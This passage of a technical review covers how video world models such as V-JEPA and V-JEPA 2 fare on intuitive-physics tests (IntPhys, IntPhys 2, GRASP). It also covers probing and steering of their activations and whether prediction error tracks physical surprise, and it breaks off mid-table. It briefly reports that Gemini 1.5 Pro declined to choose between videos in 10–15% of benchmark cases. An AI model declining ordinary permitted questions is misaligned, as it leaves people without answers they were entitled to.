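The context length and the frame rate limit how much earlier video the model can use. On IntPhys, the researchers used windows of 16 frames at 7.5 frames per second, about two seconds of video. With a context of four frames, V-JEPA gets roughly half a second of video and predicts the next second and a half. If a ball rolled behind a screen before the window began, the model has no information about it. A lower frame rate makes the window cover more time, but fast events can happen between frames.

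For most of the tests, Garrido and colleagues tried several context lengths and reported the best one for each property and model. This shows each model at its best but inflates the scores somewhat. The researchers point out that infants aren't told which property an experiment is about. When they used a single context length throughout, V-JEPA's accuracy fell but stayed above chance. Short contexts often worked best, even when the model saw only two frames and predicted the next fourteen. The researchers suggest that V-JEPA may find it easier to carry a visible ball forward into a long prediction than to recall a ball from early in its context.

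Whether to use the average or the maximum error depends on the task. In the object permanence pairs of IntPhys, the average error was only about 0.008 higher on the impossible video, on scores of around 0.56. This 1.4% difference is about as small as PLATO's weakest effect, but it was consistent enough to identify the impossible video in nearly every pair because both videos in a pair show the same scene. Average errors varied more than this between scenes (standard deviations of 0.012 to 0.016), so the average is little help in judging a single video. The maximum error separated single videos better. It was about 0.61 for impossible videos and 0.58 for possible ones.

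### Results by physical property

The team used three benchmarks and trained on none of them. IntPhys has pairs of closely matched simulated videos. GRASP is also simulated and covers more properties, but its designers meant each video to be judged on its own. InfLevel-lab uses real footage. The best version of V-JEPA averaged 98% on IntPhys, 66% on GRASP and 62% on InfLevel-lab.

The comparison models did little better than untrained networks. One was VideoMAEv2, which fills in hidden parts of videos like V-JEPA but predicts pixels. The others were Qwen2-VL and Gemini 1.5 Pro, multimodal language models from 2024. The language models have no comparable prediction error, so the researchers showed them both videos and asked which one broke the laws of physics. They counted it as an error when Gemini declined to choose, which happened in 10–15% of cases.

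The untrained networks, which have random weights, are an important control. They have learned nothing about physics, but their errors still respond to differences in the pixels. If they score well above 50%, the videos in the pairs are not well matched. The table lists the properties on which five training runs of a smaller V-JEPA, which learned from tutorial videos only, did significantly better than 20 untrained networks.

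| Benchmark | Property | V-JEPA (%) | Untrained (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| IntPhys | Object permanence | 85.7 | 51.4 |
| IntPhys | Continuity | 86.3 | 51.2 |
| IntPhys | Shape constancy | 83.7 | 51.7 |
| GRASP | Support | 98.1 | 58.4 |
| GRASP | Gravity | 74.9 | 55.3 |
| GRASP | Object permanence | 70.7 | 54.1 |
| GRASP | Continuity | 65.0 | 55.0 |
| GRASP | Inertia | 62.0 | 54.3 |
| InfLevel-lab | Object permanence | 72.1 | 52.5 |

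V-JEPA showed no significant gain on colour constancy, solidity or collision in GRASP, or on gravity or solidity in InfLevel-lab.

V-JEPA probably fails on InfLevel-lab because the tests depend on an earlier clip that its window is too short to include. That clip shows, for instance, whether a cup has a bottom, and without it the test video doesn't show which outcome is impossible. When Garrido and colleagues relabelled the videos as if every cup had a bottom, V-JEPA's accuracy rose, but so did the accuracy of the untrained networks. An object that falls through a cup then bounces on the table, which is harder to predict than an object that stays put, so the relabelled pairs are no longer a fair match.

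The researchers guess that V-JEPA does poorly on solidity and collision because the frame rate is too low, objects rarely collide in the training videos, or a model has to act on objects to learn how they interact. Their experiments don't distinguish between these explanations. The 98% on support is evidence against a general failure at relations between objects, although an unsupported object may look odd in a single frame. Colour constancy needs another explanation because it involves only one object. Perhaps the encoder discards some colour information as unimportant detail.

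### How much video, and how large a model?

V-JEPA's usual training set combines three collections. The researchers trained a separate model on each and tested it on IntPhys. The model trained on Something-Something (short clips of simple actions with objects) scored almost at chance, the one trained on Kinetics (human activities) did better, and the one trained on HowTo100M (tutorials) did best. However, HowTo100M contains about 15 years of video, while the other two together contain about three months.

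To isolate the effect of data quantity, the team trained on random samples of HowTo100M. With 0.1% of it, or 128 hours, V-JEPA still got over 70% of pairs right on every IntPhys property. The abstract describes a comparable amount as one week of unique video. But every training run processed the equivalent of 30 years of video, so the model went through the 128 hours roughly two thousand times, which an infant can't do with its own experience.

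Model size and the pattern of hidden blocks mattered less than one might expect. A model with 115 million parameters, small by current standards, scored over 85%. Hiding random patches instead of large blocks lowered scores by about 5 points on IntPhys, compared with about 20 points on ordinary video classification. Hiding the end of each clip as well, which makes training more like the test, seemed to make the results slightly worse.

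Garrido and colleagues see these results as a challenge to the core knowledge hypothesis, which holds that humans have innate or early-developing systems for representing objects, space and number. The results show that a network can reach high accuracy on IntPhys without built-in representations of objects. They leave open how infants recognise impossible events, and whether V-JEPA has learned to represent something like objects. Researchers have since trained layerwise probes on its successor, V-JEPA 2, to find out what that model's activations encode.

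V-JEPA also outscored people on the private IntPhys test set. Human participants got 12.5% of pairs wrong on object permanence, 14.5% on shape constancy and 30% on continuity, while V-JEPA got less than 0.3% wrong on each. The margin was much smaller on single videos, where the error is the chance that a random possible video gets a higher surprise score than a random impossible one. For continuity violations behind a screen, V-JEPA's error was 43.9% and the human error was 47%, both close to guessing. V-JEPA's error was 7.8% when the continuity violations happened in plain view.

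### IntPhys 2

People probably did so badly on IntPhys partly because its occluders were plain, artificial-looking walls. Bordes, Garrido and colleagues (2025) tried to make the hidden events more natural in *IntPhys 2* by building photorealistic scenes in the game engine Unreal. An object may disappear behind a rotating cup or a rising sheet of fabric, or go out of view when the camera moves away and comes back. Every test involves occlusion, and objects stay hidden for longer than in earlier benchmarks.

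The 1,416 videos cover permanence, immutability (called unchangeableness in Physical Concepts), continuity and solidity. They come in the same kind of matched sets of four. In one set, a silver ball rolls down a path, with or without a brick in its way, and either changes course or rolls straight on. The main set has 1,012 videos in three levels of difficulty, and a held-out set of 344 resembles the hardest level. Only Meta's *Leaderboard* can score results on the held-out set, because the answers are private.

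Three people rated the plausibility of each video on a four-point scale, and the majority decided. Before they started, they watched ten videos in which everything behaved normally.

| | IntPhys 2, main (%) | IntPhys 2, held-out (%) | IntPhys (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 96.4 | 92.4 | 70–88, by property |
| V-JEPA 2 | 57.5 | 56.4 | 87.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 55.6 | 56.1 | 56.4 |
| V-JEPA | 53.8 | 54.7 | 98.3 |
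| VideoMAEv2 | 53.8 | 53.5 | 59.4 |
| GPT-4o | 53.8 | 53.2 | – |
| Cosmos | 49.4 | 48.8 | 85.4 |

The comparison favours the models. Humans judged single videos, while the prediction models only had to order pairs. For the main set, Bordes and colleagues also reported each model's best result over many settings. On the held-out set, which allowed one run per model, V-JEPA 2 ordered 97 of 172 pairs correctly. Random guessing would do at least that well about one time in twenty.

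Cosmos, a video generator from Nvidia, predicts compressed codes, which a decoder turns into pictures. Bordes and colleagues found that it performed at chance on IntPhys when they measured its prediction error in pixels, but scored about 85% when they measured the error in the codes. So part of V-JEPA's advantage over VideoMAEv2, which predicts pixels, may come from where the researchers measured the error, as well as from what the model learned. *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims* is part of a wider debate about what such errors measure.

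### Where V-JEPA's competence ends

V-JEPA's score fell from 98% on IntPhys to 54% on IntPhys 2, so its success did not carry over, but IntPhys 2 changed several conditions at once. Realistic scenery is probably not the main cause, because V-JEPA scored 52% on the easy level, which has a tiled floor and brightly coloured spheres and cubes, and 57% on the hard level. Camera movement doesn't explain the fall either, since both V-JEPA models did somewhat better with a moving camera. These subsets are small, so the exact figures aren't reliable, but neither change seems to account for a drop of more than forty points.

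Bordes and colleagues point to memory as a notable factor. V-JEPA did best with windows of under three seconds, which are too short for most of the events in IntPhys 2. But a longer window is apparently not enough, since V-JEPA 2 did best with eight-second windows and still scored only 57.5%. In one simple scene with a fixed camera, the researchers gave V-JEPA almost 200 frames of context, enough to include the ball before it disappeared. The prediction error rose when the ball rolled into view and sped up, but when the ball was due to reappear, the error was no higher in the impossible videos than in the possible ones.

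The competence boundary therefore seems to depend on how long an object stays hidden, as it may have for PLATO. Locating it would require lengthening the occlusion step by step while keeping everything else the same. Knowing exactly when each violation happens would also help, and *PhysTrace* (2026) adds those times to the IntPhys 2 videos.

### Results from 2026

Later results on IntPhys 2 are not much better. In *PhysMRV*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked four open video-language models whether each video was plausible. The models scored between 48% and 50%. Giving them descriptions of similar events and the relevant physical rules raised the best score to about 54%. One model called nearly everything plausible. The paper's main comparison doesn't include the strongest commercial systems of 2026, which may do better.

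Some of these failures may come from how the models use visual information. *From Priors to Perception* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a video in which dominoes fall although a ball never touches them. GPT-4o explained the fall by a transfer of kinetic energy. VideoLLaMA3 also described a collision that never happened, but it reported the gap between the ball and the dominoes when the researchers asked about a single frame. Fine-tuning on matched pairs of videos improved the models' judgements, and Zhao and colleagues report that the gains extended to IntPhys 2.

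Probes also recover some information about plausibility. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026) used labelled videos to train probes to tell possible events from impossible ones. Their accuracy on IntPhys 2 was roughly 55% to 68% for several video models, including V-JEPA 2. This suggests that the activations may hold more information about plausibility than the surprise score uses, but even with labels, the probes remained far below human accuracy.

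### Training on what infants see

After only a few months of experience, infants expect hidden objects to persist, so perhaps V-JEPA needs different training video. Su, LeGris and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data*, trained it on SAYCam, which contains 472 hours of head-camera video from three children between 6 and 32 months old. They compared its performance on IntPhys 2 with that of three other models.

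| Model | Training video | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | SAYCam, 472 hours | 50 |
| VideoMAE | SAYCam | 53 |
| V-JEPA | HowTo100M sample, 128 hours | 54 |
| V-JEPA 2 | Mixed collection, over 1.7 million hours | 52 |

The result suggests that a few hundred hours of video from a child's view aren't enough for V-JEPA to pass this test. Thousands of times more video didn't help V-JEPA 2 much either. But all four models scored close to chance, so the result can't establish whether infant video is better or worse than internet video for learning physics. Even the 128-hour model, which had scored above 70% on every property of the original IntPhys, showed almost none of that ability here. Testing the SAYCam model on IntPhys would be a more informative comparison.

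The result also doesn't establish Su and colleagues' cautious suggestion that learning physics takes more than vision. If V-JEPA can't keep track of an object for as long as IntPhys 2 requires, it will fail no matter which videos it trains on. The surprise curves fit this explanation. They were nearly the same for possible and impossible videos, even in a pair that every V-JEPA model ordered correctly, so a little noise could decide which average was higher.

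The cameras recorded each child for about two hours a week, a small fraction of what the child saw, and Su and colleagues acknowledge that a larger collection of the same kind might work better. The videos also leave out the child's own actions and movements. Su and colleagues propose training on BabyView, a collection of head-camera videos with accelerometer readings, so that a model could relate changes in the picture to head movements.

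## Where physical information sits inside V-JEPA 2

V-JEPA's surprise scores on IntPhys could come from something like ADEPT's physics engine, with a single record of each object's position and velocity used for every event. They could also come from many separate computations, each useful for one kind of judgement. In *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*, Joseph, Garrido and colleagues (2026) studied this question by examining the internals of V-JEPA 2, the successor model.

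Psychologists have a similar dispute about people. On the physics-engine account, people run approximate simulations using a small set of variables, such as velocity, that they reuse for many problems. On the rival account, they use different rules and shortcuts for different problems. Joseph and colleagues conclude that V-JEPA 2 is closer to the second account, with physical information spread over many dimensions and organised by task. They have good evidence about the depth in the network at which this information becomes readable, but weaker evidence that different tasks don't share it.

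### A probe at every layer

V-JEPA 2's encoder divides a video into patches, small squares that each cover two frames, and passes their activations through a stack of layers (24 in the Large version). Joseph and colleagues froze the encoder and averaged the activations over all patches at each layer. They trained a linear probe on these averages to tell possible IntPhys videos from impossible ones. They tested three sizes of V-JEPA 2 (Large, Huge and Giant) and VideoMAE-v2, which predicts pixels.

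Unlike a surprise score, the probe needs training videos labelled as possible or impossible. It reads activations that the encoder computed from the whole clip, including the violation. If those activations encode only that a ball was present in one frame and absent in the next, labelled examples can still teach the probe to classify such disappearances as impossible, even if the model would never have predicted that the ball would stay. High accuracy therefore shows that a layer's activations separate the two kinds of video, but not that the model predicted the possible outcome.

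In all three sizes of V-JEPA 2, the probe was near chance (50%) in the early layers and then jumped to roughly 85–95% about a third of the way through the encoder. Joseph and colleagues call this transition the Physics Emergence Zone. Accuracy peaked in the middle third and declined towards the output. The jump came at the same depth for object permanence, shape constancy and continuity, and with more flexible probes that kept the patches separate.

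The largest VideoMAE-v2 model showed a similar jump, but the smaller ones did not reliably show one. In *Causal Physics Steering in Video World Models via Concept Activation Vectors*, Alam (2026) found that probe accuracy in VideoMAE-base, a 12-layer model, barely rose between the first layer (69.8%) and the sixth (70.1%), where it peaked.

To connect the probe with prediction, Joseph and colleagues trained a new predictor on each layer's activations in V-JEPA 2 Large and measured its prediction error on IntPhys videos. Predictors trained on activations from the middle of the encoder did best, but the one trained on the first layer also did well, although the linear probe had failed there. A predictor is itself a network, so it can probably compute much of what the early activations lack.

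Other researchers have since found the middle-layer pattern in models that Joseph and colleagues didn't study. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* examined video diffusion models, which generate a video by gradually removing noise. It ran this process backwards, from real videos to noise, and probed the activations along the way. In one model, WAN, plausibility was most readable at block 22 of 30, well past one third of the way through. Probes on the compressed videos that the models take as input did no better than chance, so the readable signal must arise inside the models.

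The decline towards the output may not be general. Punzo, Caselli and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?*, probed V-JEPA 2 at four depths, using matched video pairs from the MVP benchmark. They counted a pair as correct only if the probe labelled both videos correctly, so random guessing would score 25%. With MLP probes, the score rose from 51.6% at a quarter of the depth to 86.3% at the final layer. Linear probes also did best at the final layer.

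### Tasks with and without the jump

Joseph and colleagues probed V-JEPA 2 Large on four other tasks, because the jump would mean little if every kind of information became readable at the same depth. They call these control tasks, but the labels were real, unlike the random labels in Hewitt and Liang's control tasks.

Three of the tasks did not show the jump: counting the objects in a simulated scene, classifying photographs from ImageNet, and classifying short clips of actions from Something-Something. A single frame or a brief movement can often be enough for these. The fourth task, telling shuffled videos from normal ones, did show the jump. Like IntPhys, it depends on the order of events over the whole clip, so the jump seems specific to this kind of information.

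However, some information about motion is readable earlier. Musa, Forghani and colleagues (2026), in *What, Where, and How*, trained linear probes to recognise 15 kinds of camera movement, such as panning left or zooming in. The same kind of probe stayed near chance on IntPhys 2 at every layer, but camera movement was already largely readable 20% of the way through the models. This may be because averaging over patches preserves the signal from a panning camera, which shifts the whole picture the same way, but dilutes the signal from a moving ball, which affects only a few patches.

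### Speed and direction in the toy-ball videos

To find out which physical quantities become readable at the transition, Joseph and colleagues simulated videos, viewed from above, of a ball moving across a frictionless floor. The 392 videos combined eight directions, seven speeds and seven starting positions, and each lasted two thirds of a second. In another 280 videos, the ball accelerated steadily from rest.

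They scored the probes with R², the share of the variation in a quantity that the probe's predictions explain. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that always guesses the average scores 0. Because 359 degrees and 1 degree are almost the same direction, the direction probe predicted the sine and cosine of the angle instead of the angle.

Speed was readable from the earliest layers, but direction became reliably readable only at the transition. Horizontal velocity depends on both,

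horizontal velocity = speed × cos(direction),

and it also became more readable there.

Information about direction seems to change from local to global. In the early layers, it is tied to particular places in the picture, and no single patch carries enough to determine direction. Between layers 7 and 8 of V-JEPA 2 Large (counting from zero), direction becomes readable from individual patches across the frame, and probes trained on one half of the frame begin to work on the other half.

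A direction probe can succeed by reading position instead. *V-JEPA-LM* (2026) reports test clips in which the object's position at the first time step already reveals its direction. On those clips, a probe on SigLIP, an image model, scored 97.4%, close to the 98.8% for V-JEPA. Joseph and colleagues removed this cue by randomising the starting positions. But those positions all lay within a square four metres wide, and the fastest balls travelled more than four metres, so a fast ball moving straight to the right always finished to the right of every possible starting point. Position could explain some of the probe's success, and results for the slow balls alone would show how much.

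Joseph and colleagues also found that acceleration was readable as early as velocity. They count this as evidence against the physics-engine account, in which a model should compute velocity first and then derive acceleration from it. The design of the videos makes this argument weak. A ball that starts at rest and accelerates at a rate *a* for a time *T* has an average speed of *aT*/2. Every clip was equally long, so average speed was exactly proportional to acceleration, and a probe could predict acceleration perfectly by reading average speed.

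### What the angles between subspaces mean

Direction and plausibility become readable at the same depth. If V-JEPA 2 computed plausibility using a reusable record of direction, the two might occupy the same part of the activation space. To test this, Joseph and colleagues first had to find all the dimensions that carry each kind of information. They trained a direction probe, removed the dimensions it used from the activations, trained another probe on what was left, and repeated this until the probes failed. Together, the dimensions the probes used form a subspace. At most of the layers from the transition onwards, the direction subspace had 66 to 136 dimensions out of 1,024, the speed subspace had 20 to 30, and the plausibility subspace had 7 to 15.

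They then measured the principal angles between the subspaces. The smallest principal angle is the angle between the closest pair of vectors, one from each subspace. The next is the smallest angle between vectors perpendicular to that pair, and so on. If the columns of **A** are perpendicular unit vectors that span one subspace, and the columns of **B** are the same for the other, the cosines of these angles are the singular values of **A**ᵀ**B**. An angle of 0° means the subspaces share a dimension, and if all the angles are 90°, the subspaces are perpendicular.

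At these layers, the average angle was 69–75° between direction and plausibility, and 80–83° between speed and plausibility. Direction looks closer to plausibility than speed does, but the difference comes from the sizes of the subspaces. On average, a random unit vector in *d* dimensions has a fraction *k*/*d* of its squared length inside a subspace of *k* dimensions, so its typical angle to that subspace is about

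arccos √(*k*/*d*).

At layer 8, the direction subspace had 136 dimensions, so the angle expected by chance was 68.6°, and the measured angle was 69.1°. The speed subspace had 28 dimensions, so the expected angle was 80.5°, and the measured angle was 80.7°. Joseph and colleagues make the equivalent comparison for the overlap between the subspaces and also find no more than chance would produce.

They conclude that this rules out reuse of direction in the plausibility task. That is too strong, because a network can use a variable to compute a result without storing the result in the same subspace. Suppose a ball passes behind a screen. Let *a* be +1 if the ball is moving right when it disappears and −1 if it is moving left, and let *b* be its direction when it reappears, coded the same way. If the ball cannot turn round behind the screen, the event is possible when *a* × *b* = +1 and impossible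 when *a* × *b* = −1. If all four combinations are equally common, the product is uncorrelated with *a* and with *b*. A network could compute the product and store it in a dimension at 90° to those that store *a* and *b*. It would then use direction in every judgement, but the subspace test would show no overlap.

A physics engine might even produce near-perpendicular subspaces. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on sequences generated by five independent hidden processes. The networks represented each process in its own subspace, perpendicular to the others, and used about 10 dimensions in total, whereas a joint representation of all five would have used 242. In that experiment, perpendicular subspaces were a sign that the network had separated the variables.

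Noise could also explain the chance-level overlap. Alam points out that IntPhys has only 360 labelled videos suitable for these probes. A probe with 1,024 dimensions can fit so few labels in many different ways, so its weights may be partly arbitrary. Arbitrary weights would give chance-level overlap whatever the network did. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) avoids part of this problem in a language model by using interventions to find the subspaces. Some of these subspaces overlapped much more than random ones, so the method can detect sharing.

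### Suppressing attention near the transition

In a transformer, attention heads let each patch take in information from other patches. Joseph and colleagues noticed that some heads begin to draw mainly on patches nearby in space and time at the transition. To test whether these local connections matter, they set the attention between nearby patches to zero in the transition layers and rescaled the remaining attention. The picture is 14 patches wide and the clip has eight time steps.

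| Attention removed | Direction (R²) | IntPhys (%) | ImageNet (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.97 | 78.3 | 33.7 |
| Within 3 patches | 0.95 | 67.2 | 33.3 |
| Within 7 patches | 0.93 | 62.2 | 33.5 |
| Within 1 time step | 0.94 | 76.4 | 33.3 |
| Within 3 time steps | 0.83 | 51.9 | 30.3 |
| Both: 3 patches, 1 time step | 0.14 | 61.7 | 33.1 |
| Both: 13 patches, 6 time steps | below 0 | 50.8 | 11.2 |

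Removing attention within three time steps lowered IntPhys accuracy from 78.3% to 51.9%, erasing about 93% of its margin over guessing. ImageNet accuracy fell by only a tenth, from 33.7% to 30.3%. This is good evidence that judging plausibility depends on attention across time in these layers, but weaker evidence that the local connections are the important ones, because the intervention leaves patches near the middle of the clip only one of the eight time steps to attend to. Removing attention within one time step had little effect on IntPhys.

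Joseph and colleagues take the results to mean that direction and plausibility rely on the same attention mechanism. But the interventions affected the two tasks differently. When they removed attention within three patches, direction scored 0.95 and IntPhys 67.2%. Also removing attention within one time step reduced direction to 0.14, while IntPhys fell only to 61.7%. Most of the remaining plausibility signal survived when direction was almost unreadable. This result supports separate codes better than the angles do, although the researchers measured direction on the toy-ball videos and plausibility on IntPhys.

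Interventions in diffusion models also show why probe accuracy alone can't show where a model computes something. In *The Invisible Hand of Physics*, adding noise to WAN's early blocks, especially blocks 3 to 5, reduced the plausibility of its generated videos most, as judged by a probe. But plausibility was easiest to read from block 22. The early blocks may do computations whose results only become easy to read much later.

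### Steering motion direction

Joseph and colleagues also tried to steer V-JEPA 2's activations, which means changing the direction of motion they encode. Many units near the end of the transition each respond most strongly to one direction, and their preferred directions cover the full circle, similar to neurons in the primate visual cortex. But changing only this ring of preferred directions did not effectively steer the activations.

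The researchers then took clips of balls moving in eight directions and adjusted the layer 8 activations so that their sequence of direction probes would read 90 degrees for every clip. Adjusting the activations along only one probe's dimensions left an average error of more than 80 degrees, about the same as no steering, while adjusting them along all the probes' dimensions brought the error below half a degree.

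That last figure comes from the main analysis. In a stricter test, the researchers trained a new probe on videos they had not used to build the steering, and used it to measure the result. The error fell from 82.9 degrees to 11.9 when they changed the 40 dimensions of 20 probes. With one to five probes, the error stayed above 50 degrees.

A separate probe is necessary because a probe can always steer its own reading. Alam steered VideoMAE-base by adding a multiple α of the probe's normalised weights to the activations. The probe's score then becomes

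**w** · (**h** + α**w**/‖**w**‖) + b = **w** · **h** + b + α‖**w**‖,

so a large enough α will push every video to the same answer, whatever **w** encodes. Alam reports that a single direction was enough to control the plausibility judgement, but the same probe supplied the steering direction and judged the result. Alam also reports that steering worked only up to the sixth layer. Since the probe read the sixth layer, changes to later layers could not have reached it.

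The need for dozens of dimensions mostly confirms that the direction code is redundant. If 20 or more probes can each read direction from a different part of the activations, changing one part leaves the others intact, and the output of a new probe that draws on all of them will barely change. The experiment also measures only what a probe reads after steering, not whether V-JEPA 2 would then predict a ball moving in the new direction.

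Being able to read a quantity from a network's activations does not guarantee being able to change it through them. Modgil (2026), in *Readable Is Not Steerable*, trained small networks on simulated fluid flow and decoded their activations back into flow fields. In exploratory work, one direction in the activations gave an almost perfect reading of how the flow's energy was divided between large and small swirls, but pushing the activations along that direction did not change the decoded flow.

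### A physics engine or task-specific codes?

The high dimensionality of the direction code is the clearest evidence against a compact physics engine. Two numbers are enough to describe the ball's direction, but V-JEPA 2 Large spreads this information over dozens of dimensions. Direction can also be read from patches all over the picture, whereas a typical physics engine would keep one record for each object. The attention interventions add some support, since plausibility could still be partly read when direction could not.

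None of this shows whether V-JEPA 2 reuses its representation of direction across tasks. Evidence that the representation isn't compact doesn't count against reuse, because a code spread over many dimensions can still serve several tasks. Evidence that the model represents motion as speed and direction, instead of horizontal and vertical velocity, is also only weak evidence against a physics engine, which could use either description. Liu (2026), in *Probing the Latent World*, argues that V-JEPA 2 has a shared physical core, but bases this on small differences between categories of human action.

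The main gap in the subspace comparison is that it used only linear probes. On the MVP pairs, Punzo and colleagues got only 47.9% of pairs right with a linear probe on V-JEPA 2, but 94.4% with a probe that used attention to combine information across patches and time. Some of the difference may come from computation in the stronger probe itself, but a linear probe on averaged activations clearly misses a lot of usable information. The subspace comparison can therefore show that two linear readouts don't overlap, but it can't rule out a nonlinear computation that takes direction as its input.

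Joseph and colleagues acknowledge that their methods measure the accessibility of information and coarse causal effects, but do not reveal a complete mechanism. They also did not test collisions or forces, where a reusable record of velocity would be most useful. A more direct test of reuse would be to reverse the encoded direction of a ball while it is hidden behind a screen in a physically possible IntPhys video. If V-JEPA 2 uses direction to judge continuity, its surprise should rise when the ball reappears on its original path.

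## Whether prediction error measures physical surprise

V-JEPA's 98% on IntPhys is evidence about physics only if the impossible events caused the extra prediction error. Other things, such as a new colour, a sudden movement or a cluttered scene, can also raise it. The small network LeWorldModel is a good first case because its designers tested it with both probes and a VoE test, and another team later checked what else raises its error.

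Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, describe a world model with about 15 million parameters that trains on a single graphics processor in a few hours. Like V-JEPA, it predicts representations instead of pixels, but it also receives an agent's actions. An encoder turns each frame into a vector **z** of 192 numbers. A predictor takes **z** and the action *a*, and predicts the vector for the next frame. Training reduces

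loss = ‖predictor(**z**ₜ, *a*ₜ) − **z**ₜ₊₁‖² + λ × penalty,

where λ sets the weight of the penalty. The penalty pushes the vectors towards a bell-shaped spread, so the encoder can't make prediction trivial by giving every frame the same vector.

The team trained the model separately on several simulated tasks. In TwoRoom, a dot moves through a door from one room to another. In Push-T, a blue dot pushes a grey T-shaped block. In OGBench-Cube, a robot arm moves a cube. Linear probes on the Push-T vectors recovered the block's position with a correlation of 0.99 and its angle with one of 0.90. In the cube task, the cube's position was just as readable (0.997), but its rotation about the vertical axis was almost unreadable (0.06). An MLP probe raised that correlation only to 0.16.

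Halfway through a run in the VoE test, the researchers either teleported objects to random positions or abruptly changed an object's colour. Teleporting raised the prediction error significantly in all three tasks. The colour changes raised it less, and not significantly. Maes and colleagues conclude that the model is more sensitive to physical changes than to visual ones.

The comparison isn't quite fair because the two changes differ in size. In Push-T, the teleport moved both the dot and the block, while the colour change affected only the block. The same test gave different results for two other world models, PLDM and DINO-WM. In TwoRoom and Push-T, both models' errors rose significantly for colour changes as well as teleports. In the cube task, neither model's error rose reliably for either change.

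### Wrong actions and wrong colours

In their November 2026 preprint *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims*, Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev tested LeWorldModel, DINO-WM and JEPA-WM.

The first test checked whether the models use the actions they receive. It changed only the action given to the predictor and kept the frame to be predicted the same. Reversing the action raised the average error in all three models, over 256 runs per task. This is good evidence that the models have learned something about how actions change a scene.

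The researchers then shifted the hue in the target frame without moving any objects, and this also raised the error. At the stronger of two settings on Push-T, the hue shift added more error than the reversed action did in all three models.

| Target frame | Action given | DINO-WM error |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing moves | Correct | 0.062 |
| Nothing moves, hue shifted | Correct | 0.112 |
| Normal movement | Correct | 0.219 |
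| Same movement | Reversed | 0.222 |

The hue shift raised the prediction error by 0.050, and the reversed action raised it by only 0.003. The largest difference was between a moving scene and a still one, where the error was 0.157 higher for the moving scene even though the action was correct in both. Judging frames by the size of their error would therefore make ordinary movement look more suspicious than a wrong colour.

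These results seem to contradict the weak effect of colour that Maes and colleagues found in LeWorldModel. The choice of colour may partly explain the difference. Hristov and colleagues painted the Push-T block either the same blue as the agent or an orange that changed the pixels by the same amount. LeWorldModel's error was higher for the blue block in 233 of 256 runs. They had repainted only the target frame, so the prediction was identical in both cases. The errors differed because the encoder moved the blue block's representation further from the original than the orange block's.

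Sensitivity to colour isn't necessarily a fault. In Push-T, colour helps identify the agent, and an object that suddenly changes colour violates a physical expectation. But the tests show that impossible motion is not the only cause of a large error.

### A ball above a platform or a gap

To separate motion from whether it obeys physics, Hristov and colleagues designed scenes in which the same motion could be possible or impossible. A ball drops towards a small platform, which is solid in half of the scenes and has a gap under the ball in the other half. The ball then either stops at the platform's height or falls past it.

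| Setting | Ball stops | Ball keeps falling |
|---|---|---|
| Solid platform | Possible | Impossible |
| Gap | Impossible | Possible |

The team rendered 256 versions of the scene, with different ball sizes, starting positions, cameras and colours. They gave V-JEPA 2 Giant the first second of each clip and measured its prediction error over the next three seconds. In each version, the stopping and falling clips began with the same frames, so the model made the same prediction for both, and any difference in error had to come from the endings.

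In both settings, the average error was higher when the ball stopped, and by almost the same amount. Stopping was impossible over the gap but possible on the solid platform, so the error for impossible clips was 0.0069 higher than for possible ones over the gap and 0.0067 lower on the platform. The gap result alone would look like a successful VoE test, but averaged over the two settings, the difference between impossible and possible clips is about 0.0001, well within the margin of error.

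The prediction error therefore followed the motion, whether or not the motion obeyed the laws of physics. The same reversal appeared when the researchers shifted the hue throughout the clip. One possible explanation is that the ball is still falling when the first second ends and reaches the platform a fraction of a second later. A predictor that continued the fall would predict well when the ball kept falling and badly when it stopped. The experiment doesn't test this explanation.

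The result also doesn't prove that V-JEPA 2 has learned nothing about support. All the clips come from one family of simple scenes, and the model may not have detected the gap. The platform's appearance and shadows differ between the settings, although this can't explain why stopping had the higher error in each setting.

### False alarms and missed violations

A surprise detector would have to judge clips one at a time. The simplest way is to choose a threshold and flag every clip whose error reaches it. Hristov and colleagues chose the threshold that worked best on 24 separate versions of the scene, then applied it unchanged to the 256 test versions. A false alarm is a possible clip that the threshold flags, and a miss is an impossible clip that it doesn't. The two error rates combine into

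balanced accuracy = 100% − (false-alarm rate + miss rate) / 2.

| Setting | False alarms (%) | Misses (%) | Balanced accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solid platform | 100.0 | 45.7 | 27.1 |
| Gap | 37.9 | 0.8 | 80.7 |
| Both | 69.0 | 23.2 | 53.9 |

The overall figure of 53.9%, slightly better than guessing, is the mean of 80.7% over the gap, which is fairly good, and 27.1% on the platform, which is much worse than guessing. The threshold flagged every clip in which the ball landed on the solid platform and stayed there.

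A better threshold wouldn't have solved the problem. The researchers also calculated the chance that a random impossible clip has a higher error than a random possible one, a measure that doesn't depend on any threshold. It was 88% over the gap and 8% on the platform, where the possible clip nearly always had the higher error. With the two settings pooled, it was 50%.

### Still frames and changed colours

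The ball experiment used one kind of scene, so Hristov and colleagues also studied what affects prediction error in more varied videos. They took 192 simulated clips from the Physion++ benchmark, showing collisions, falling dominoes and objects pushed into water. They cut the clips into 16-frame windows and made still versions of each window by repeating its first, middle or last frame. A person would find the still versions easy to predict because nothing happens in them, but V-JEPA 2 Large had a higher average error on them than on the originals. In about 84% of windows, the original's error was no higher than the average for its still versions.

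Average prediction error fell when the researchers shifted the hue of a whole clip or darkened it, even though neither change made the physics simpler. When they changed only the last four frames, the average effect was too uncertain to tell whether the error rose or fell.

These controls are harder to interpret than the ball experiment. A frozen video may simply be unusual for a model trained on natural footage, and repeating a frame changes the context as well as the ending. The scoring program also processed all 16 frames before selecting the context frames, so information about the ending could reach the predictor. The 84% therefore isn't a false-alarm rate, but it does rule out treating a high error as a sign that something unexpected moved.

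### What the activations contain

A network could contain physical information even if its prediction error doesn't reflect it. Hristov and colleagues tested this by training linear probes on activations from IntPhys 2 videos. One probe was trained to distinguish possible videos from impossible ones. Another was trained to identify which of four versions of a video had produced the activations: the original, a hue-shifted copy, a darkened copy or a copy with selected colours changed. They tested the probes on scenes not used in training.

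| Source of the probe's input | Possible or impossible (%) | Version of the video (%) |
|---|---|---|
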